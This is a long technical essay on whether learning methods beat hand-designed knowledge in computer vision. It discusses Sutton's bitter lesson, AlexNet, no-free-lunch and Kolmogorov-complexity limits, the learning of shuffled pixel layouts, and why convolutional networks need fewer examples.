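The first layer learned 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. Many of them respond to edges or stripes of a particular direction and width, and others respond to blobs of colour. Nobody had specified an edge filter, so this is good evidence that a learner can find what designers used to supply, although the assumptions built into convolution helped. The hardware also affected the filters. The network was too big for one graphics card, so it was split across two, which exchanged information only at certain layers. In every run, one card ended up with mostly colourless filters and the other with mostly coloured ones.

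Krizhevsky and his colleagues wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task, so their network needed "lots of prior knowledge". They chose convolution partly to build in knowledge of images. Other choices were not specific to images. For example, a small test network reached the same training error six times faster when it replaced negative sums with zero than when it used an older function.

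AlexNet also had predecessors. Jürgen Schmidhuber points out that his group published a similar network, DanNet, a few months earlier. But most vision researchers switched to deep networks in the year or two after AlexNet's win. By 2015, the error had fallen by another factor of three, to close to the human level on still images.

The winners' explanation differs a little from Sutton's. They agree that learning scales better than hand-engineering, and in 2012 they already expected faster hardware and bigger datasets alone to improve results. But they call the labelled dataset the "essential missing ingredient". Cheap computation would have achieved much less without the people who labelled the photographs.

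### Twenty years of conference abstracts

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure how far vision research has moved in Sutton's direction. They sampled 200 papers a year from 2005 to 2024 from CVPR, a major computer vision conference, and gave the titles and abstracts to three language models. The models scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five scales:

- learning over engineering
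- search over hand-made rules of thumb
- the ability to improve with more computation
- generality
- fundamental principles over imitation of the brain

The average scores for learning and for improvement with computation rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, but the score for search did not. This is odd because the instructions counted gradient descent as search, and almost all deep networks use it. Perhaps authors rarely mention gradient descent in an abstract because readers take it for granted. The three models' scores agreed fairly well on four of the scales and hardly at all on fundamental principles.

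Yousefi and Collins also compared each paper's total score with its citations. The link was strongest for papers from 2015, where the score accounted for 17% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale). In 13 of the 20 years, it accounted for 5% or less. Among the 2017 papers, each extra point on the 50-point score was associated with about 20% more citations.

The study supports the claim that vision researchers changed their methods, but it can't show why. Abstracts record what researchers worked on and chose to advertise, so the scores would also have risen if learned methods had just become easier to publish. Abstracts also don't show how many designs someone tried by hand before one worked. No human experts checked the scores, and the language models' instructions summarised Sutton's thesis, so the models may have scored papers higher for using his vocabulary.

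### Brooks and the total cost

A week after Sutton's post, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton had counted only one kind of human effort. People design the convolutional front end of a network so that it can recognise an object anywhere in the frame. Brooks thought that making the network learn this as well would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Like other defenders of design, he also counted people's choices of architecture, training method, images and labels as human effort. He called it "sleight of hand" to move the intellectual work somewhere else and then say that humans are no longer involved.

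Brooks's best example is colour. A network trained for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks says people don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red and their vision corrects for the lighting. He argues that teaching a network this correction with special training images builds in as much knowledge as programming it directly. AlexNet's training fits his description, since it randomly altered the colours of the images to build in the knowledge that lighting doesn't change what an object is.

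Sutton's essay already concedes convolution, and experiments on networks without it can test Brooks's guess about how much computation they need. Labels differ from convolution because someone who labels a photograph "leopard" has to be able to see but doesn't have to know how seeing works. ImageNet's labellers were online workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and they needed no theory of edges or shading. Labels do still support Brooks's conclusion that one should count everything a solution requires, including all the human ingenuity.

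The choice of architecture is harder for Sutton to dismiss, although Jeff Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms would use search to choose the architecture too. A reader who commented under Brooks's essay suggested a sensible compromise, which is to build in knowledge that rules out wrong solutions but not right ones. Convolution seems to come close to this. It greatly reduces the number of weights, and Krizhevsky and his colleagues expected it to make the best achievable performance only slightly worse.

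KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020) raises the concern that Sutton's lesson makes insights from neuroscience and psychology look useless for progress in AI. AlexNet is a counterexample to that reading, because a step that imitates how neighbouring neurons inhibit each other lowered its top-5 error rate by 1.2 percentage points.

Brooks also disputed the premise that available computation would keep growing rapidly. He reported that some computer architects were seeing the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthen from one year to 20 years. He added that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 watts for a human brain, and that only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks.

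Training computation kept growing anyway. *Compute-intensive models*, a database of large training runs, puts Grok-3, a model for text and images that xAI released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That is a billion times as much as AlexNet. But xAI used 100,000 chips and AlexNet was trained on two, so a factor of 50,000 came from more chips. Faster chips and longer training account for the remaining factor of about 20,000. The computation became available, but much of it only to organisations that could pay for it, so Brooks's point about expense has held up better than his point about Moore's law.

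### Different networks for images and for sound

In online forum debates of the 2010s, critics made the related objection that deep learning wasn't really general, because researchers tuned a separate network for each kind of task. They said that nobody used the same network for images and sound because it wouldn't have worked well, and that only a few specialists could tune one well enough to match the best results. They expected specialisation to increase, with three-dimensional geometry built into vision networks and the hierarchy of grammar built into language networks.

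Defenders of general methods replied that one design had learned to play many different Atari games. Another participant described a colleague who had never taken a linguistics class but was building a program to interpret sentences. The participant concluded that methods were fairly general, even though each task needed some tuning.

The objection was largely right at the time. AlexNet's layers, for instance, assume a two-dimensional image. But the objection has been a poor forecast of later designs. Researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 for translating text, and they now use the same basic design for text, images and sound. They split text into fragments of words, recordings into short slices of time and images into patches, and the layers can then process all three in the same way.

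A weaker form of the objection still holds. People still choose how to divide the input, what task to train on and how large the updates should be, and choices that work well for photographs may work poorly for speech. A shared design also doesn't settle whether a transformer needs more images than a convolutional network to reach the same accuracy. The role of geometry is also unsettled, though the vision researcher Vincent Sitzmann now extends Sutton's reasoning to hand-chosen three-dimensional representations.

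## The case that no vision algorithm is completely general

One transformer design now handles text, images and sound. The third position in the dispute is that this range has a limit, because no algorithm can learn every rule on every kind of input. People can hold this view without favouring hand-designed vision. In *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*, Bengio and LeCun (2007) wanted learning methods that require very little prior knowledge, but they cited a theorem from the 1990s as the reason that the search for a completely general one is "doomed to failure".

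### Eight images and four possible answers

In 1996, David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem. It shows that every learner has the same average accuracy on inputs it hasn't seen, if the average is taken over every possible way of labelling the inputs and each way is treated as equally likely. With two possible labels, that average is 50%, the same as guessing.

Images of three pixels, each black (B) or white (W), are small enough to check this by hand. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such images. A rule gives each image the label "yes" or "no", so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of six images:

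| Image | Label |
|---|---|
| WWW | no |
| WWB | no |
| BWW | no |
| WBW | yes |
| WBB | yes |
| BBB | yes |
| BWB | ? |
| BBW | ? |

The six labels rule out 252 of the 256 rules. Four are left, because each of the last two images could be a "yes" or a "no". Most people would notice that the label is "yes" whenever the middle pixel is black, and would answer "no" for BWB and "yes" for BBW. A perverse learner could notice the same pattern and give the opposite answers. The number of correct answers depends on which of the four rules is the true one:

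| True labels of BWB and BBW | Middle-pixel learner | Perverse learner |
|---|---|---|
| no, yes | 2 | 0 |
| no, no | 1 | 1 |
| yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no | 0 | 2 |

Both learners average one correct answer out of two, and so does any other learner, including one that guesses at random. This assumes that all 256 rules are equally likely, as if someone had chosen each label by tossing a coin, so the first six labels contain no information about the other two.

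Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, also describe a version that doesn't treat the rules as equally likely. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly even though another learner does it perfectly. For the middle-pixel learner, this is the task in the last row of the table. This is enough to show that no algorithm is completely general, but the task may be one that nobody would ever want a machine to do.

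### A million nerve fibres

LeCun applies the same kind of counting to human vision. In *Yann LeCun*, an AI Podcast interview, he imagines that each of the roughly one million fibres in one eye's optic nerve is either active or inactive. The visual cortex can then receive 2^1,000,000 different patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. A yes-or-no rule has to give an answer for every pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules. The interview transcript gives the number of rules as 2^1,000,000, but that is the number of patterns. LeCun concludes that the visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of the possible rules, and that humans are "ridiculously specialized".

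The corrected count makes this conclusion even safer. With *n* bits, we can completely describe at most 2^n different machines, which compute at most 2^n different rules. AlexNet's 60 million weights take up about 1.9 billion bits at 32 bits each. A machine that stored one bit in every atom of the observable universe would have about 10^80 bits, far fewer than the roughly 10^301,030 needed to write down an arbitrary rule on a million fibres.

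The argument proves too much, because it makes every physical learner extremely specialised and so gives no way to distinguish a brain from a bar-code reader. People usually want to know how much a system can learn among the tasks that come up in the world, and counting all possible rules is almost no help in answering that.

LeCun answers that people can't judge their own generality, because they can't imagine the tasks they are unable to grasp. He compares this to a gas. People can measure its pressure and temperature, but these take far fewer bits to state than the position and motion of every molecule. There might be a strong pattern in how the molecules move that humans are not wired to perceive. This is possible, though it's hard to see what would count as evidence for it.

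### General and universal intelligence

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every environment that a computer program could generate. Hassabis meant something weaker by general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which are idealised computers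 that can run any program.

In February 2026, LeCun and three co-authors answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, and say it wouldn't matter much if it were, because finite memory, time and attention would still limit people to a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

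Both sides also used chess as an example. LeCun said that humans are bad at it because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, is good only by human standards. Hassabis found it more remarkable that humans invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. These points are compatible, since people can take up many different tasks even if computers do some of them better, as Carlsen's losses to computers show.

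The weak point in Hassabis's argument is the condition that the learner has enough data. A computer that can run any program can't necessarily find the right one from examples. Even with unlimited time and memory, it can't work out the two missing labels in the three-pixel problem if somebody chose them by tossing a coin, so it has to see them. With a million fibres, it would have to see the label for every one of the 2^1,000,000 patterns. Hassabis's claim is therefore true in theory, but for arbitrary rules it means only that a learner can memorise a complete list of answers.

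However, the two sides disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests. Hassabis grants that finite systems specialise, and Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people can quickly learn a wide range of impressive things. They mostly disagree about whether to call that range "general". Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that this is only a dispute about words, and reply that words matter when they define the goal of a whole field.

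They also conclude, as a practical matter, that the AI that folds proteins should not be the AI that folds laundry. One of their arguments is that a fixed amount of energy, spread over infinitely many tasks, leaves almost none for each. That argument doesn't follow from the no-free-lunch theorem, and it ignores what tasks have in common. A network that learns to outline objects has probably learned something useful for judging depth, since depth often changes at an object's outline. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete. Experiments are needed to find out which happens in vision.

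None of this supports hand-designed vision. Goldfeder and colleagues say they agree with Sutton's bitter lesson. They think people will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but that the system will still benefit from specializing in proteins.

### A simple learner that can learn everything simple

The obvious reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that coin-toss rules don't matter. The physical world seems to follow rules that a computer could calculate, so perhaps one elegant algorithm could learn all of those. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) examined this possibility for programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. The programs had unlimited time, memory and data, and a sequence counted as learned if the program eventually stopped making mistakes on it.

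Suppose a predictor first guesses 0 and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. One can defeat it by running it and writing down the opposite of each guess. It guesses 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. The result is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, which is an easy pattern to continue, but the predictor gets every digit wrong.

The same trick works against any predictor that a computer can run. The program that writes the hostile sequence consists of the predictor itself plus a short instruction to reverse its guesses, so it is only slightly longer than the predictor. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or a predictor by the length of the shortest program for it, which is its Kolmogorov complexity. The proof then takes three steps:

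1. For every predictor, there is a sequence that it never learns, and that sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor.
2. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. The sequence it never learns must then have a complexity of more than *n* bits.
3. So the predictor itself must have a complexity of at least about *n* bits.

Making the predictor guess at random doesn't help much. The hostile program can estimate which digit the predictor is less likely to guess and write that one, which keeps the predictor's accuracy at about the level of chance. Universal induction is exempt from the theorem only because no computer can carry it out.

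This rules out a short program that learns everything up to a high level of complexity, but a short program can still learn some very complex things. Legg's example is a predictor that always guesses 0. It eventually succeeds on any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complex the beginning is.

The theorem also gives little support for building knowledge of images into a learner. Legg shows that a predictor only slightly more complex than *n* bits can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to *n* bits. A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, so the main obstacle would be computation rather than program size, because this predictor runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel. Almost all of its length stores one number, the count of those programs that produce output forever, which isn't knowledge about vision or any other subject. Legg adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem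 limits what mathematics can prove about very powerful predictors.

### Short rules that no practical learner can find

Legg's sequences are rather artificial, since each is built to defeat a particular predictor. Cryptography provides rules that should each defeat all practical learners. In the 1980s, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to construct pseudorandom functions. Anyone who has the secret key, a short string of bits, can compute such a function quickly. Without the key, no efficient program can tell the function's outputs from coin tosses. A learner that predicted unseen outputs better than chance could tell them apart, so no efficient learner can predict them better than chance.

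Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant extended this kind of result to rules that look much simpler, such as formulas that combine yes-or-no inputs with "and", "or" and "not". They showed that if certain problems in number theory are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can learn all such formulas of moderate size, even to slightly better than chance accuracy. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but much of computer security depends on them or similar ones.

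For example, suppose someone encrypts a million pictures of cats and dogs with one 128-bit key, using a modern cipher that adds fresh random bits to each picture. The learner receives the encrypted files and the correct labels, but not the key. A short, fast program could compute the labels by decrypting each file and running an ordinary cat-and-dog classifier. But good ciphers are meant to resist even an attacker who can choose pictures and have them encrypted. Such an attacker could create this training set, so a learner that succeeded on new files would have broken the cipher.

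Trying every key wouldn't work either. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 keys, so even if testing each one took only one operation, the compute used in a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough to test only about one in every 700 billion.

Complete generality is therefore impossible even for rules that are short and easy to compute, if the ciphers are secure. This limit is stronger than the no-free-lunch theorem because these rules are not random lookup tables. It also applies to human designers. A programmer who understands edges, shading and daylight deeply would do no better on the encrypted files than a general learner, because only the key would help.

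### Why photographs are easier than coin tosses

Goldblum and colleagues accept the no-free-lunch theorem but think it should play no part in deciding how to build real learners. They argue that short programs can describe real data from very different fields, which is almost never true of coin-toss data. At most about one in 6 × 10^29 lists of labels can be shortened by 100 bits or more. If the labels of a real dataset can be shortened by thousands of bits, they almost certainly didn't come from coin tosses.

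Goldblum and colleagues tested this by using trained networks to compress labels. If a dataset has 50,000 images in ten equally common categories, a plain list of the labels takes about 166,000 bits. With a network that gives each correct label a probability of 90%, the labels take only about 7,600 bits, because the list only has to resolve the network's remaining uncertainty. The description of the network also counts towards the total, so this saves space only if the network can be compressed to less than about 158,000 bits. They found large savings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, and on most of the spreadsheet-style datasets they tested.

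They next claim that neural networks tend to learn simple rules, whatever field the networks were designed for. In the most surprising experiment, they gave a convolutional network tables of data, some of them about advertisement clicks or flight delays. Each column became one pixel of a small image, although neighbouring columns were not specially related. The network's built-in assumptions about images were therefore wrong for this data, but it still predicted well. A mathematical guarantee based only on how much the trained network could be compressed accounted for most of its accuracy.

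Other experiments tested language models on number sequences generated from short formulas; for example, (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probabilities to sequences that needed longer formulas, and larger versions gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did. GPT-2 also favoured simple, repetitive sequences before training, when its weights were random, so some of the preference comes from the architecture.

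Goldblum and colleagues argue that a computer can also pick the right model for each dataset, a job that a defender of specialised methods could say still needs people. Someone who tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best one can be 99% sure that its measured accuracy is within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy. They also combined a small convolutional network, which was better on the CIFAR photographs, with a large vision transformer, which was better on ImageNet. The combination did well on both when it was penalised for relying on the transformer.

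These results are good evidence that the same mild preference for simplicity is useful in many fields, but weaker evidence that it is all a learner needs. The experiment with tables shows that a vision network does far better than chance on flight delays, but not that it is as accurate as a method built for tables or learns from as few examples. The encrypted photographs also show that simplicity alone doesn't make a rule learnable, since their rule is short. Real data must be simple in a way that a practical learner can discover. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, which prevents them from carrying out many simple algorithms.

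Bengio and LeCun had reached a similar compromise in 2007. They recommended looking for broad assumptions, which reflect the general structure of the world, rather than strong ones, which suit a few tasks. Dileep George and colleagues, who base their vision models on ideas from neuroscience, likewise argue that a learner should have neither too many assumptions nor too few.

With three-pixel images, a learner that considers all 256 rules needs to see all eight labels. A learner that assumes the label depends on the colour of a single pixel has only six rules to choose from, and three well-chosen images (WWW, BWW and WBW) are enough to identify the right one. A learner that considers only one rule needs no examples, but it can't learn any other rule. The second learner is the best of the three if its assumption is true, but it can't learn a rule that depends on two pixels at once.

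Bengio and LeCun also suggest why broad assumptions might be easy to find. A brain is part of the physical world it has to model, so assumptions that suit the world may be simple to express in the brain. For example, nerve fibres can keep the same neighbours on the way from the eye to the brain by following chemical gradients.

### Shuffling the pixels

In the same interview, LeCun uses what he calls a nasty trick to illustrate how specialised human vision is. Suppose a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that permanently reconnects the fibres in a random order. LeCun says there is "no way in hell" that the child would learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to nearby neurons, and the device would send neighbouring points of the image to distant parts of the cortex.

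The idea goes back to a 1992 paper by LeCun and John Denker. As Bengio and LeCun summarise it, if every order of the fibres were equally likely, the genome would have too few bits to specify the right one, and no lifetime would be long enough to learn it. The claim about the genome seems doubtful, because specifying one order of a million fibres takes about 18.5 million bits and the human genome has about 6 billion. Storing the order would be a very wasteful use of genes, but it would fit. The claim about learning matters more here because it would also apply to machines.

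A fixed shuffle is easier to undo than good encryption, even though there are far more possible shuffles than encryption keys. The 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image can go in more than 10^214,000 different orders, while a 128-bit cipher has only about 10^38 keys. The shuffle is easier to undo because it preserves the relationships between pixels, which good encryption removes. Two pixels that usually had the same brightness before the shuffle still do afterwards, even if they are now far apart.

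Four pixels in a row are enough to see how this helps. Suppose there are twelve images. Three are entirely black, three are entirely white, and the other six each have one border, with black on one side and white on the other (BWWW, BBWW, BBBW and their opposites). Somebody has connected the four pixels to wires A, B, C and D in an unknown order. The learner can only count how many of the twelve images give two wires the same colour:

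| Pair of wires | Images in which they match |
|---|---|
| A and C | 10 |
| A and D | 10 |
| B and D | 10 |
| A and B | 8 |
| C and D | 8 |
| B and C | 6 |

The pairs that match most often are probably neighbours. A is next to C and D, and D is next to B, so the order must be C, A, D, B. The other counts fit, since wires two places apart match eight times and the two ends match six times. The learner can't tell which end of the row is on the left, but a mirror image is just as useful for learning to see. The learner needed no labels and didn't have to try the 24 possible orders one by one.

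In *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues (2007) did the same with real pictures. They took images of objects on cluttered backgrounds, reduced them to 27 by 27 pixels and treated the order of the 729 pixels as unknown. For each pair of pixels, they calculated the correlation, which measures how closely the two brightness values rise and fall together. They ignored its sign, because two pixels whose brightness reliably changes in opposite directions are also likely to be close, for instance on either side of an edge.

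They then turned strong correlations into short distances and linked each pixel to its four nearest neighbours. To estimate the distance between pixels further apart, they added up the links along the shortest path between them. Finally, they arranged all the pixels on a flat surface so that the distances fitted as well as possible. After allowing for rotation, mirroring and scale, they measured how far each pixel was from its true place:

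| Images used | Typical error, in pixels |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.25 |
| 50 | 2.43 |
| 100 | 1.68 |
| 1,000 | 1.21 |
| 2,000 | 1.13 |

There are about 10^1,772 possible orders of 729 pixels, yet 2,000 images were enough to place each pixel to within about one pixel of its correct position. Le Roux and colleagues explain that every set of images provides a separate measurement for each of the roughly 265,000 pairs of pixels, which is far more informative than a single score for a whole arrangement. They concluded that LeCun and Denker's conjecture was probably wrong. Bengio, who had repeated the conjecture with LeCun in the chapter on scaling, was one of Le Roux's coauthors.

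The method does contain assumptions. Le Roux and colleagues set it to look for two dimensions, although the data also suggested that number. It depends on nearby pixels having related values, but this property isn't specific to photographs. The method also worked on recordings of blues music converted into grids of time and pitch.

### Networks that don't know where the pixels are

Le Roux and colleagues restored the layout with a separate procedure. A network might also learn the layout while learning to recognise objects. *Perceiver* (2021) describes an early large test of this with ImageNet photographs. The Perceiver is a kind of transformer with 512 internal slots that collect information from all 50,176 pixels. This takes about 26 million comparisons, while comparing all the pixels with one another would take about 2.5 billion.

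A transformer has no built-in sense of where its pieces are, so each pixel usually comes with a set of extra numbers that encode its position. The Perceiver's developers shuffled the pixels of every image in one fixed way, but only after they had attached these position codes. Most of the networks in their comparison could therefore still read off where each pixel really belonged. The table shows how often each network's first guess was right:

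| Network | Normal images | Shuffled images | Given true positions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 73.5% | 39.4% | yes |
| Vision transformer with 16-by-16 patches | 76.7% | 61.7% | yes |
| Plain transformer, images reduced to 64 by 64 | 57.0% | 57.0% | yes |
| Perceiver | 78.0% | 78.0% | yes |
| Perceiver with learned positions | 70.9% | 70.9% | no |

The convolutional network did badly for the reason LeCun gives in the case of the brain. Its filters combine pixels that arrive next to each other, and after the shuffle those pixels were unrelated. The Perceiver's 78.0% on shuffled images is less impressive than it looks, because the model was given each pixel's true position and does not use the order in which pixels arrive.

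The last row tests LeCun's argument most directly. In this version, each pixel's position code started as random numbers, and training adjusted the codes along with the weights. The network was given no information about the layout and still chose the right category out of 1,000 for 70.9% of the images. The missing layout information probably explains only part of the drop from 78.0%, because this network also read the image fewer times. The standard version read it eight times, but training with learned positions was unstable at that setting, so the developers had the network read the image only once.

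Later versions did better. *Perceiver IO* (2021) reports 72.7% for an improved design without any information about the layout, compared with 67.6% for the original Perceiver. *HiP* (2022) reports that training Perceiver IO to fill in randomly hidden pixels before it learned the categories raised its accuracy from 76% to 81.5%, again with learned positions. The 81.5% result is higher than any in the 2021 table, including those of networks that had the true layout, although the training differed in other ways too.

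Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, gave a more ordinary transformer each pixel as a separate input. The network had to learn all the positions from scratch, so shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way would have made no difference. They compared it with transformers of the same size that received patches of 2 by 2 pixels. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, the pixel version scored 86.4% and the patch version 83.7%. On ImageNet at reduced resolution, the largest pixel version scored 76.9% and the largest patch version 75.6%. The pixel version also made smaller errors in estimating depth. This is a better test of whether a network has learned the layout than naming the main object.

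Using single pixels instead of patches of 16 by 16 pixels takes much more computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is split into 256 times as many pieces, which gives about 65,000 times as many pairs to compare. Nguyen and colleagues present their network as a way to investigate the question and don't recommend it for practical use.

They also found that swapping pixels across the whole image before cutting it into patches of 256 pixels each can reduce accuracy a lot. With about 40% of the pixels moved, a standard vision transformer's accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 80.5%, but with nearly all of them moved, it fell to 57.6%. They attribute this drop to the transformer using the same weights for every patch. In a normal image, the first number in a patch always comes from its top left corner. After the shuffle, it comes from an unrelated place in each patch, so sharing weights no longer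 makes sense. Sharing weights causes no such problem when each patch is a single pixel, because brightness means the same thing wherever the pixel is.

LeCun's argument therefore holds for learners whose local wiring is fixed, which may well include the visual cortex, but not for learners in general. However, the Perceiver's developers cropped and altered their training photographs before the network received them, and cropping requires knowing which pixels are neighbours. Someone who had only seen shuffled images couldn't have cropped them at first, but could have recovered the layout from a few thousand unlabelled images, as Le Roux and colleagues did, and then cropped the images or applied convolution.

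## How much knowledge of images the network must contain

Networks can recover the layout of scrambled images from data, but a designer who knows the layout can build it in from the start, usually with convolution. Researchers have tested how much this small amount of built-in knowledge helps, both by removing it from networks and by adding more.

### What convolution assumes

Suppose a layer takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and outputs 64 numbers for every position, so that it has 150,528 inputs and 3,211,264 outputs. A fully connected layer of this size has about 4.8 × 10^11 weights, which would fill nearly a terabyte at two bytes each. A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters connects the same inputs and outputs with 1,728 weights, about 280 million times fewer.

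Locality reduces the number of weights in the layer to about 87 million, because each output depends only on the 3-by-3 pixels around it and so needs 27 weights instead of 150,528. Sharing the same 64 filters across all 50,176 positions reduces the number further, to 1,728.

Sharing weights also makes the layer equivariant to shifts. The edge filter that subtracts neighbouring pixels turns the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 5 into 0, 5, 0, 0. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 and the output becomes 0, 0, 5, 0, so the response also moves one pixel. With separate weights at every position, a network could learn to detect the edge in one place and miss it in the next. Equivariance doesn't require locality, since a shared filter as large as the whole image would also be equivariant if it wrapped around at the borders. But 64 such filters would have 9.6 million weights.

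Convolutional networks are built on the assumptions that a feature detector is equally useful everywhere in an image and that features can be detected from nearby pixels. Neither is exactly true of photographs. Sky is usually at the top, so a cloud detector is more useful there than at the bottom, and seeing that a face is symmetrical requires comparing pixels that are far apart. Convolutional networks still work because later layers combine responses from distant places, and because the last layers often treat positions differently.

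### Why a fully connected network can need more examples

With enough units, a fully connected network can compute anything a convolutional one can, provided that training sets most of its weights to zero and makes the others equal across positions. The advantage of convolution must therefore lie in which weights training finds. *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (Li, Zhang and Arora, 2020) proved that on some tasks the usual training methods need far more examples to train a fully connected network than a convolutional one.

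In their warm-up example, each input is a row of *d* numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that number. Suppose *d* is 4 and a network has seen 1, 0, 0, 0 with the label "plus" and 0, −1, 0, 0 with the label "minus". The next input is 0, 0, 1, 0. A convolutional network that uses one weight at every position can label this input correctly after a single example, because what it learns at one position applies to all positions.

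Rotating all the data usually doesn't change a fully connected network's predictions. Rotation here means mixing all *d* input numbers into *d* new ones while preserving lengths and angles, rather than turning the picture on its side. For example, a rotation can replace two pixels *a* and *b* with (*a* + *b*)/√2 and (*a* − *b*)/√2. Each unit in the network's first layer computes a weighted sum of the inputs (a dot product), which stays the same if the inputs and weights rotate together. Training usually starts from random weights that favour no direction, and each update adds multiples of the training inputs to the first layer's weights, so the weights rotate with the data.

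All the inputs in this example have the same length, so the network's answer to a new input can depend only on that input's dot products with the training inputs. The inputs 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0, 0, −1, 0 each have a dot product of 0 with both training inputs, so the network is equally likely to answer "plus" to either, although their labels differ. After *d*/2 examples, at least half of the positions are still new, and the network does no better than chance on those.

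In the main task, the *d* numbers come independently from a bell curve, and the label is "yes" if the squares of the first half add up to more than the squares of the second half. For the row 3, 1, 2, 1, the totals are 10 and 5, so the label is "yes". Li and colleagues proved that any learner blind to rotations needs on the order of *d*² examples, while a convolutional network needs a number that doesn't grow with *d*.

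A rough count shows where the *d*² comes from. A learner that is blind to rotations does equally well on every rotated version of a task, so it can't learn this rule unless it can learn all the rotated versions from the same number of examples. With two numbers, the rule compares how far a point lies along two perpendicular axes. The rotated versions differ only in the angle of the axes, so there is one unknown to find. With *d* numbers there are *d*²/4 unknowns, and each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit. A convolutional network can square every value, add up each half and learn one weight for each total. It has the same two weights to learn whether the row has four numbers or 3,072. (Its designer does have to choose blocks for adding up that don't straddle the middle, which takes a little knowledge of the task.)

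A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and 3,072² is about 9.4 million. This figure only indicates scale, because the theorem gives a rate of growth rather than an exact count. The number of unknowns would be 2.4 million. CIFAR-10, whose photographs are this size, has 50,000 training images. Li and colleagues also trained networks to judge whether an image of this size had more red or more green, measured by the sum of squares. The convolutional networks consistently beat the fully connected ones, on both random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs.

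The bound holds for a fully connected network of any width and depth, but only for some training methods. It doesn't hold for Adam, a popular method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Training with Adam is still unaffected by the order of the network's inputs, and for such methods Li and colleagues proved a weaker bound, on the order of *d* examples, using a different task that resembles telling textures apart. For small colour images, that would be thousands of examples instead of millions.

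The theorem also supports no definite conclusion about cats and dogs, because it concerns an artificial rule applied to numbers that are independent of one another. Unlabelled examples of such numbers contain no clue about which inputs belong together, whereas photographs contain many, as the experiments on recovering a scrambled layout showed. The theorem also doesn't cover networks that start from weights trained on other images. Nor does it cover networks whose training images people have cropped or shifted, because shifting an image requires knowing its layout. The result is a strong reason to expect fully connected networks to learn slowly from scratch, but it doesn't establish how much harder it is to learn to see without convolution.

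### Attempts to do without it

Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, tested the two assumptions separately. The experiments used a deep network with eight convolutional layers and a shallow one with a single convolutional layer, each followed by two fully connected layers. For each network there was a second version with the same local connections but separate weights at every position, and a third with all possible connections. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 4,000 passes through the training images:

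| Version | Deep network | Shallow network |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 89.8% | 87.1% |
| Local, with separate weights | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| Fully connected | 63.6% | 78.6% |

Removing shared weights lowered accuracy by one to four points. Removing locality as well lowered it by another 7 points in the shallow network and 22 in the deep one. The number of weights doesn't explain the larger drop, since the shallow local network had 147 million, more than half the fully connected version's 256 million. Neyshabur removed sharing first each time, so the table doesn't show how much sharing would help a network without locality.

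Neyshabur then tried to get a fully connected network to learn locality, using a training procedure that keeps shrinking the weights and sets small ones to zero so that only useful connections survive. The network reached 85.2% on CIFAR-10, almost as much as the shallow local network. The previous record for a fully connected network was 78.6%, which had required heavy data augmentation and a separate round of training beforehand. Most of the surviving connections ran to small neighbourhoods of pixels, so a preference for few connections was enough to produce locality even though the procedure did not specify it.

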